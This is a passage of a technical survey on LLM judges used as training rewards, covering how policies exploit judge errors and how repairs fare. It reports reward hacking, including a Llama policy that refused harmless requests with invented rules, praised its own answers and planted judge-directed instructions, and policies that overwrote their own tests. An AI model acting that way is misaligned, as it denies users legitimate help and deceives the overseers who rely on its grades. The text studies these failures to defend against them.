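The third column uses the factor J from the analysis of random errors. Half of the benchmark's answers are correct, so accuracy is 1 − (f₊ + f₋)/2, and therefore

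$$J=1-f_+-f_-=2\times\text{accuracy}-1.$$

If Qwen3-1.7B's errors were random, a J of 0.62 should have slowed the policy's learning without reversing it. The policy got worse, which suggests either that it learned to trigger the judge's errors or that the judge was much less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark. Yan and colleagues did not look for reward hacking, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

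The thresholds are rough because the experiment had only four judges, two with accuracies of 81% or below and two with accuracies of 92% or above. The two more accurate judges were also larger than the policy, and the other two were not, so the runs can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of size.

Accuracy also counts accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equal errors, though they have different effects. A judge with 81% accuracy on this benchmark might accept every right answer and 38% of the wrong ones, or reject every wrong answer and 38% of the right ones. The first judge gives a policy many more mistakes to exploit. Hugging Face's rule-based checker scored only 67.0% overall, largely because it did little better than chance on multiple-choice and free-text questions. That score alone is a poor guide to how the checker would perform as a reward for numerical problems,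 where its accuracy was 85.6%.

Among better graders, benchmark accuracy predicts training results poorly. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that marked answers against checklists and trained better policies than specialized reward models did, although it was less accurate than they were on RewardBench, a standard test of graders. They also report that xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved a policy by only 0.8 points more than using the checker.

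The same judge can also be good enough for one task and too weak for another. Qwen3-4B improved a 3-billion-parameter policy here when it compared final answers with a reference. In Plesner and colleagues' programming experiment, it had to predict test results without running the code, and an 8-billion-parameter policy probably exploited it. The two experiments also used different policies, but predicting what a program will do is much harder than comparing two numbers.

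### Whether the judge could solve the problem

A judge that can solve a problem should find it easier to recognize a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having their 15 models judge answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, without reference answers. They compared each judge's solving ability with its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected.

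Across all problems, better solvers were better judges. The relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9. It did not hold on hard problems, which the models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 0.65 as solving ability increased. On hard questions in the other two areas, more capable models were barely better judges.

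The researchers then used judges to filter answers, keeping only those the judge accepted. When the answers came from a strong model or the problems were very hard, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge made little difference. Neither judge helped much in these cases, raising the share of correct answers by at most 10 percentage points, so the similar results don't show that a cheap judge is good enough.

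GPT-4o helped most when it judged weaker models. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B initially scored 10.3 percentage points lower than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. A judge seems to become less useful as the model it grades approaches its own ability.

These judges saw the answer before they had written their own. The experiments with judges that answer first showed that a judge often fails to use its full solving ability when it grades this way.

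### Larger judges and empty answers

A larger, more accurate judge isn't necessarily more robust. Zhao and colleagues tested how well seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, judged their ten empty responses and ordinary answers. They report exact false-positive rates for two sizes and chart the rest.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (kappa) | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Acceptance of empty responses |
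|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.10 | 55.2% | Lowest |
| 1.5B | 0.83 | 84.0% | Much higher |
| 3B | 0.81 | 88.4% | Much higher |
| 7B | 0.85 | 89.1% | Low (12.6%) |
| 14B | 0.92 | 92.4% | Low |
| 32B | 0.90 | 93.3% | Higher again |
| 72B | 0.89 | 94.3% | 66.8% |

The smallest model accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts on ordinary answers were little better than guesses. Among the usable judges, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters were the most robust. Increasing the judge's size from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised its accuracy on ordinary answers by about five points but made it five times as likely to accept an empty response.

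This pattern may be specific to Qwen2.5. Llama-3 accepted 76.9% of the empty responses at 8 billion parameters and 80.6% at 70 billion, so size made little difference. OpenAI's o1 was more accurate than any of the Qwen judges on VerifyBench and accepted only 6.0%. A developer therefore can't infer a judge's robustness from its size.

Letting a judge reason before it decides can also make it easier to exploit. Zhao and colleagues had two of the judges reason first and took the majority of five verdicts. The table shows the average share of empty responses that each judge accepted.

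| Test set | 7B, direct verdict | 7B, reasoning and voting | 72B, direct verdict | 72B, reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 9.0% | 34.6% | 51.4% | 5.3% |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2% | 23.9% | 62.3% | 34.5% |
| GSM8K | 12.8% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 22.1% | 51.6% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| AIME | 3.9% | 4.2% | 54.0% | 38.1% |

The smaller judge's mathematics results fit the earlier suspicion that a judge sometimes compares the reference with its own solution instead of with the response. Reasoning hurt this judge most on grade-school arithmetic, which a 7-billion-parameter model can usually solve, and hardly at all on AIME, which it usually can't. If this explanation is right, being able to solve the problems made the judge less robust. But it wouldn't explain why reasoning helped the larger judge so much on general-knowledge questions.

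### Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

These tests used fixed responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, compared judges of different sizes in actual training runs in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The runs used general requests without a single correct answer. The researchers treated OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. It also evaluated the trained policies but never rewarded them directly.

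The smaller judges came in two kinds. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score immediately. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score. They then practiced with GRPO, where a judge that gave score ŝ when gpt-oss-120b had given s earned a reward of

$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}.$$

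A judge that was off by three points thus earned 0.89, and one that returned no valid score earned −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their answers properly, because they had previously produced endless or malformed output 5% to 10% of the time.

Each judge then supplied the reward for three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The runs used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about five days. Running a reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the policy.

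Policies exploited every non-reasoning judge. Their training rewards approached the maximum of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b first rose and then fell sharply. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and began to fall later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline, and neither did adding a drift penalty.

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The policies trained with them also approached the maximum training reward, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the scores still declined eventually, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of that size.

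The researchers inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b. It consistently refused harmless requests, justified the refusals with invented rules, and added text that praised its own answer or imitated instructions to the judge. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's prompt several times to warn against this behavior, but the model still failed to detect it.

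The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In another run, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each answer separately. The table shows how both policies did against other models.

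| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with the comparing judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

An 8-billion-parameter model thus scored higher at creative writing than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, in the first case with answers that often refused to write anything. The policy trained with the comparing judge also invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements. These results show that a weaker policy can fool a stronger judge. Llama-3.1-8B is much less capable than gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1, and it never trained on the verdicts of either.

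The judge had to resist every trick that turned up in training, while the policy needed only one that worked.

### Why similar judges gave different results

The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers did not predict the outcome of training. The table compares several of Liu and colleagues' scoring judges. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and multiplied by 100.

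| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | The policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned only through GRPO | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

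With the rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt, the 14-billion-parameter judge had the highest agreement of the five, but policies still exploited it. Two other judges had almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, but policies exploited one and kept improving under the other. Unlike the others, the judges whose policies kept improving had been trained to imitate the stronger model's reasoning as well as its scores.

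The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982. Policies hacked the 43-token judge most severely, and both shorter-reasoning judges produced policies that scored lower on average than those trained with the 982-token judge.

A plausible explanation is that judges imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning reward much the same answers as it does, including deceptive ones. Tricks that worked on the other judges did not work on gpt-oss-120b, so its scores revealed the hacking, but tricks that worked on the imitators also worked on it. By contrast, Multi-sub RM, which learned only its teacher's verdicts, did not share its teacher's tolerance of empty responses.

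Reasoning judges made hacking harder to detect with this particular reference judge, so the experiment doesn't show that they are safer. A shorter run might also have looked like a success, because the rapid rise began only after at least 700 steps. In the rubric experiments, gpt-oss-120b itself was a much safer training judge than GPT-4o-mini, but those runs were shorter and used a different policy, so they can't rule out similar deception.

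The choice of policy also mattered. Liu and colleagues' two Qwen policies did not match the Llama policy's results on Arena-Hard, despite training with the same kinds of judge. In the experiment where policies could overwrite their own tests, the Qwen models cheated, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated little. Model families seem to differ in which exploits they learn easily, and none seems generally prone to cheating in training or resistant to it.

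### Why a judge can become less accurate as the policy improves

A judge that works well at the start of training may work badly later, even if the policy learns no special trick for fooling it. The best evidence is a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

A simple calculation can reproduce these numbers. Suppose mistakes are either obvious, such as a contradiction, or hidden in an otherwise coherent solution, and that the judge rejects 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the hidden ones. If three quarters of a weak model's mistakes are obvious, the judge rejects 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70% of them. If only a tenth of a strong model's mistakes are obvious, the judge rejects 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18% of them.

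Training also shifts a policy's mistakes toward those the judge can't detect. The judge gives obvious mistakes a low reward, so the policy learns to avoid them. It often gives hidden mistakes a high reward, so training doesn't discourage them and may make them more frequent.

This can make a good validation result misleading. Suppose the judge accepts every correct answer, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues saw with strong models. On an equal mix of right and wrong answers, its accuracy would be (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% on the weaker model's answers and (1 + 0.17)/2 = 58.5% on the stronger model's. J would fall from 0.68 to 0.17, leaving a quarter of the learning signal even if all the errors were random.

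The two models in this comparison are separate systems, so the drop is probably larger than one training run would cause. But almost all the judges rejected fewer mistakes from stronger models, and the pattern also held for reasoning models, a 235-billion-parameter judge and other prompts.

### The limit near zero false positives

There is also a theoretical reason why an ordinary accuracy test can miss the errors that matter. Suppose a judge gives each answer a score, and the developer keeps only answers above a threshold. If a share c of the answers is correct, and T and F are the shares of correct and wrong answers that pass, the share of correct answers among those kept is

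$$\frac{cT}{cT+(1-c)F}.$$

For a given c, this depends only on the ratio T/F. Raising the threshold lowers both T and F, so the developer needs more samples to find an answer that passes. With enough samples, the developer can set the threshold so high that almost no wrong answer passes. The best achievable accuracy then depends on the value of T/F as F approaches zero. This value is the slope at the far left of the *ROC curve*, which plots T against F for every threshold.

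Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are correct, and two judges each pass 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones at an ordinary threshold. Half of the answers each judge passes are then correct, and a test at this threshold can't tell the judges apart. Both pass correct answers at 4 times the rate of wrong ones. If that ratio stays at 4 for the first judge as the threshold rises, no number of samples will raise the share of correct answers above 50%. If it rises to 100 for the second judge, the share reaches 96%.

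Gupta and Joshi attribute this limit to Florian Dorner and colleagues. They add that measurements made with little computation can't predict it, because they never reach the strict thresholds. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the analysis to the generator. How close a selection method comes to the best possible result depends on both the judge's ROC curve and how well the generator's samples cover the good answers.

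These results apply to choosing among answers from a model that doesn't change. Training adds a problem, because the policy changes which wrong answers it writes. But a judge's behavior at the top of its scale matters in training too. Most of Liu and colleagues' policies ended up with scores close to 9, so the judges were ranking answers within a narrow range that may have contained few of the examples they were originally tested on.

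### What no one has measured during training

According to Gupta and Joshi, no study has directly measured whether a policy produces more exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning than tests on fixed answers suggest. They treat the decline in accuracy as a hypothesis for judges that have a reference answer. The evidence from Zhou and colleagues comes from judges without a reference and models that were not being trained. A reference might prevent much of the decline, since the final answer of a coherent but wrong solution still would not match it.

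Training experiments with other graders provide some evidence. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a frozen process reward model became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on. In the GSM8K experiment where a policy trained on its own verdicts, the judge's false-positive rate rose although the policy became no more accurate. Rewarding convincing mistakes was therefore enough to raise the rate.

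Researchers could separate the two effects by training one copy of a policy on a judge's verdicts and another on correct answers, then having the same frozen judge grade both copies' mistakes at regular intervals. If the judge also accepted more of the second copy's mistakes over time, that would show that greater ability alone makes mistakes harder to catch. The GSM8K experiment included a control run of this kind, but the policy's accuracy rose by only about 3 points, too little to test the idea.

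## Making the judge harder to exploit

A larger judge isn't reliably harder to fool, so researchers have also tried retraining judges on bad answers, rewriting prompts, combining several graders and changing the rubrics. Some of these repairs work very well on a fixed list of trick answers. But a policy in training can try answers that aren't on the list, so using the repaired judge as a reward is a more informative test.

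### Retraining on empty answers

Zhao and colleagues started from the 160,000 graded answers used to train Multi-sub RM. They had GPT-4o-mini write new step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each. A typical first sentence is a statement that one needs to find the mode, the median and the average, without any calculation. They labeled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original data and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. They call these judges Master-RM. None of the ten empty responses used for testing appeared in the added data.

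The table compares three judges built on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Judge | Fine-tuning data | Average acceptance of empty responses | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None for judging | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

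Most of the drop in the average came from the ordinary graded answers, although the two fine-tuned judges also used a different prompt than the general model did. The added sentences mattered mainly on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four test sets, Multi-sub RM already accepted 0.1% or less.

Master-RM also generalized beyond its added training examples, which were full sentences, and became better at rejecting blank spaces and colons. The retraining reduced accuracy on ordinary answers only slightly. Master-RM-7B scored 94.5% on VerifyBench, compared with 95.0% for Multi-sub RM, and scored slightly higher than Multi-sub RM on a harder version of the test.

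Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only on fixed answers and did not train a policy on its verdicts. The added examples also cover only the beginnings of solutions. The researchers suggest studying phrases at the end, such as a claim to have checked the work, which some policies have learned to add.

### A hardened judge as the reward

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that did return a retrained judge to RL training as the reward. The researchers used the binary judge with which half of the MATH runs had collapsed. They looked for short strings that made the judge accept wrong answers, searching within text it was likely to produce. They then fine-tuned the judge to reject these strings and used it in GRPO.

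With the hardened judge, the mean number of false positives over ten runs fell from 655 to 42. The median fell about fourfold, from 168 to 40, and a few very bad runs account for much of the larger drop in the mean. False positives from the original judge had caused eight collapses across two datasets, and the hardened judge prevented all of them.

A developer could harden a judge this way before training starts, because the strings came from a search rather than from mistakes that a policy had exploited. However, a new search found other strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A string accepted 31% of the time still earns more reward than honest attempts on problems the policy solves less often than that.

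A simpler method might have provided some of this protection. Empty outputs made up 88% of the false positives that policies had discovered in this study, and a short program can reject empty outputs before they reach the judge. The policy might then have found another exploit.

### Changing the prompt

Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt when studying why judges accept empty responses, and this can also be a fix. The table shows the average acceptance rates for two Qwen2.5 judges.

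| Test set | 72B, with question | 72B, without | 7B, with question | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt requires no extra resources and, on average, almost eliminates the problem for the larger judge on mathematics. But on MATH, the smaller judge still accepted the word "Solution" 22.2% of the time without the question, compared with 31.0% with it.

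Zhao and colleagues recommend omitting the question from the judge's prompt only for mathematics, because in other subjects a judge often needs it to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. They tested the change only on empty responses, so it is unclear whether omitting the question also makes the judge reject more correct answers. The closest thing to a test of this change during training is Huang and colleagues' run with their original judge, whose prompt omitted the question but also warned against nonsense.

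Having the judge reason before giving a verdict, and taking the majority of five verdicts, mostly helped the Llama judges, though it made Qwen2.5-7B far worse on the grade-school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate for empty responses fell from 82.0% to about 8% on AIME and from 85.6% to 42.5% on MATH, but barely changed on GSM8K. Llama-3-70B's rate on GSM8K rose from 83.4% to 96.7%.

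Voting can make a judge worse because it amplifies whatever the judge does most of the time. If each verdict independently accepts a trick answer with probability q, the majority of five accepts it with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}q^j(1-q)^{5-j}.$$

If a judge misjudges a response with probability q, the majority of five independent votes is wrong with probability 0.16 when q = 0.3, but 0.84 when q = 0.7. Voting therefore makes occasional mistakes rarer and frequent ones more consistent, and a policy learns to exploit consistent mistakes most easily. Zhao and colleagues introduced reasoning and voting together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

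### Rules first, model second

Huang and colleagues' hybrid grader, which runs the judge only on answers the rules reject, raised the policy's average score by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The largest gains were on AIME 2024, from 15.3 to 20.4, and on the Minerva science and mathematics problems, from 37.5 to 41.2. Scores on GSM8K and OlympiadBench rose by half a point or less. Gupta and Joshi report that *TinyV*, which also runs its 1.5-billion-parameter model only after a rejection, raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6%.

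A hybrid reduces the rules' false negatives but keeps almost all of the judge's false positives. Suppose the rules reject 10% of correct answers and the judge accepts half of those. The false-negative rate then falls from 10% to 5%. But the rules also reject nearly every wrong answer, and those all go to the judge. If the judge accepts "{" 30% of the time, so does the hybrid. The run in which a policy learned to answer with a brace used this arrangement.

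Agrawal and colleagues' method gives the process reward model less influence by using it to score only groups in which the rules have accepted no answer. An answer that tricks the model therefore can't compete with an accepted one.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the judge's error rates, the training software can compensate for them. Let r̃ be the judge's reward of 0 or 1. The corrected reward is

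$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-f_+}{1-f_+-f_-}=\frac{\tilde r-f_+}{J}.$$

On average, this correction gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0. With the MATH-500 error rates of the language-model verifier from the first section, an accepted answer would get about 1.32 and a rejected one about −0.67. As J shrinks, these rewards grow in magnitude and the updates become noisier. GRPO's normalization would cancel the correction, so researchers apply it after normalizing.

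Gupta and Joshi describe a variant that needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates by having a small verifier check about 10% of the answers the rules reject. When the added errors depended on an answer's format, this variant raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the study's corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Another study corrected reward models' errors and raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

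The correction can't remove the incentive to use a trick because it treats all accepted answers alike, so "Thought Process:" would still get the same reward as a correct solution. It also failed when the reference answers were the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. No one has tested it against a false positive that a policy can learn to trigger.

### More judges

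Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven families. In the main test, each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

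If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ ≈ 2.6, so adding more judges like these would never provide even three independent votes.

The panel was also no better than its best member. The last column gives the accuracy that Kohli calculated for judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes.

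| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because a developer would need correct labels to know which judge is best. But even weighting the judges by their measured accuracy closed almost none of the gap, and the best stable method closed at most 11% of it on any test. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those.

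Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 votes.

These errors occurred on ordinary questions, and the judges were not supplying a reward. Panels may work better against empty answers, because judges differ greatly in how often they accept them. If every judge must agree, the panel's false-positive rate can't exceed that of its strictest member. One judge that catches a trick therefore protects the whole panel from it, though the developer could then use that judge alone. Unanimity offers much less protection against mistakes that look plausible to every judge, as the policy that learned to fool Zhou's panel of three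 model families showed.

Gupta and Joshi mention a method that estimates and adjusts for the errors judges share. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and stopped two of the empty responses from working, but it has not been used as a training reward.

### Leaving out part of the rubric

Developers who use rubrics can also vary which criteria count during training. A policy that opens every answer with a neat summary may earn credit for being "well organized" whatever the content. *Rubric Dropout* makes this credit less reliable by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It keeps at least three criteria, so the four-criterion rubric for iron tablets could lose only one.

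All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so no answer can outscore the others merely because its rubric was easier. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra compute for judging.

The researchers trained Qwen3 policies with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, scored the policies' answers to separate test prompts. The table shows Sonnet's average scores from late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

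| Policy | Test | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score peaked near step 200 in all three runs. By step 600 it had fallen 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5 would have worked much better, but finding that peak requires a trustworthy judge to check the policy during training.

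The decline may have continued because dropout does not change a trick's relative advantage on average. If each criterion is kept with probability 1 − f, its average contribution to the weighted sum is multiplied by 1 − f, whether or not the credit is deserved. Dropout mainly adds noise to the advantages of answers that depend on a single criterion. The paper presents this as a motivation for the method, not as an established explanation of its results.

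Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. A variant, Block Dropout, removes similar criteria as a group, so the whole group is left out about half the time. It improved Sonnet's scores further at the same dropout rate.

### Repairing the rubric before training

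Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for missing criteria before training. In one example, a rubric requires only that an answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The system alternates between attacking the rubric and repairing it. One model tries to write an answer that scores full marks despite a serious defect. The judge grades the answer against the rubric, and a separate model confirms that the defect is real. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are still intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds per prompt and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

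Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, counting how often the better answer scored higher. RubricArmor averaged 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Removing either part of the attack lowered the score, to 71.7% without writing the bad answers and to 72.8% without the goal of exploiting the rubric.

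They also used the rubrics as rewards for three policies and report the best results in 13 of 15 settings. This is encouraging, but a better benchmark score doesn't by itself show that a policy has stopped exploiting its reward. The repairs may also depend on the judge, because a revision passes only if that judge detects the defect under the new wording, and a more lenient judge might miss it. All the repair work happens before training, but it grows with the number of prompts.

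### Training a critic alongside the policy

A fixed rubric or judge can't adapt when the policy changes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, therefore train a critic together with the policy. In their main experiment, the policy writes a short biography and the critic picks a claim that is probably false. An outside validator then checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns the reward, and if it is true, the policy does. In symbols, with policy π and critic κ, the aim is

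$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)],$$

where R is 1 if answer a to prompt s passes the check c that the critic chose, and 0 otherwise. An answer passes every possible check exactly when it passes the hardest one. A perfect critic would therefore make it unnecessary to run the others.

The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B.

| Training method | Share of claims that were correct | Validator calls |
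|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every claim | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Trained critic | 88.9% | 76,800 |

On four-sentence biographies, training with the fixed reward model lowered the policy's accuracy from 69.6% to 65.4%, while training the same initial policy with the trained critic raised it to 79.6%. Wu and colleagues also had the critic propose test cases for programs, which gave higher average scores than earlier methods with 9% of the training data.

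The critic only selects what the validator checks for truth. If the validator wrongly accepts a kind of claim, training can reward the policy for making such claims. Like prover-verifier training, the method therefore depends on a source of correct verdicts, and it doesn't yet help with essays whose quality no one can check reliably.

Occasional use of a perfect verifier can help, but only partly. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one every 10 steps delayed training where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing collapse required a perfect verifier every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

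### How the repairs compare

| Repair | Errors in the tests | Main cost | Results in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on first sentences | Ten empty responses | Fine-tuning on 20,000 more examples | Not tested |
| Retraining on strings from a search | Trick strings and false positives in training | A search and fine-tuning | No collapses, but new strings still worked |
| Removing the question | Ten empty responses | Unsuitable where meaning depends on the question | Not tested on its own |
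| Reasoning and voting | Ten empty responses | Five reasoned verdicts per answer | Not tested |
| Rules first, model second | Correct answers that the rules reject | 6% to 26% more time | Gains of 2 to 3 points, but policies exploited some judges |
| Correcting for error rates | Random and format-dependent errors | Estimates of the error rates | Gains, but none shown for exploitable errors |
| Several judges | Ordinary errors and plausible mistakes | One verdict per judge | A policy exploited a panel of three |
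| Rubric Dropout | Undeserved credit for criteria | No extra judge calls | A smaller decline |
| RubricArmor | Missing and vague criteria | Up to seven rounds per prompt | Best in 13 of 15 settings |
| Trained critic | False claims and faulty programs | A second model to train and a reliable validator | More accurate answers |
| Occasional perfect rewards | Planted triggers | A perfect verifier for 10% to 50% of steps | Less damage, but the trigger remained |

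Another repair is to have the judge write down its own answer before it grades a response, but this works only if the judge can solve the problem and can compare the response's answer with its own.

Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the studies in their survey tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. A developer might combine several repairs, such as a hardened judge and a repaired rubric, but repairs that each work against one type of error may not work together.

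None of the repairs in the table has been shown to stop a policy from finding a trick that also fools the reference judge, as Liu and colleagues' Llama policy did with its invented rules. For example, the main evidence that Rubric Dropout helped was Sonnet's scores. If a policy had learned to fool both Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, the deception would have appeared in those scores as an improvement.

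## Auditing the grader before and during training

Even with these repairs, developers need to measure a grader's errors before training and notice when a policy starts exploiting them. Both are hard on open-ended tasks, which usually have no exact true reward to compare with the grader's scores.

### A task whose true reward is known

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task for which a program can calculate the true reward. Access rules allow or block a software agent's action, such as sending an email, based on ten features, including the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so the program can check them all. The policy receives the decision and writes a few sentences explaining it.

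A good explanation cites the features that caused the decision and no others. The program finds every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever the values of the rest. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to at least one of these sets, and recall R is the largest share of any single set that the explanation cites. The true reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

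In one case, the rules had blocked an intern's email, and the policy's explanation cited eight features, although only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward, the harmonic mean of the two, was about 0.55.

The researchers then weakened the verifier in seven ways and tested each version on explanations whose cited features they controlled. Some were correct, some left features out, and some cited every feature. The *selection error* is the probability that a verifier Ṽ prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half:

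$$s=P\big(\tilde V(\text{worse})>\tilde V(\text{better})\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(\tilde V(\text{worse})=\tilde V(\text{better})\big)$$

Selection error suits GRPO, which compares answers within a group. A verifier that scores every answer 0.3 too low has a selection error of zero and would do no harm. The researchers also recorded the verifier's average score minus the true reward, which is positive when the verifier scores too high on average and negative when it scores too low.

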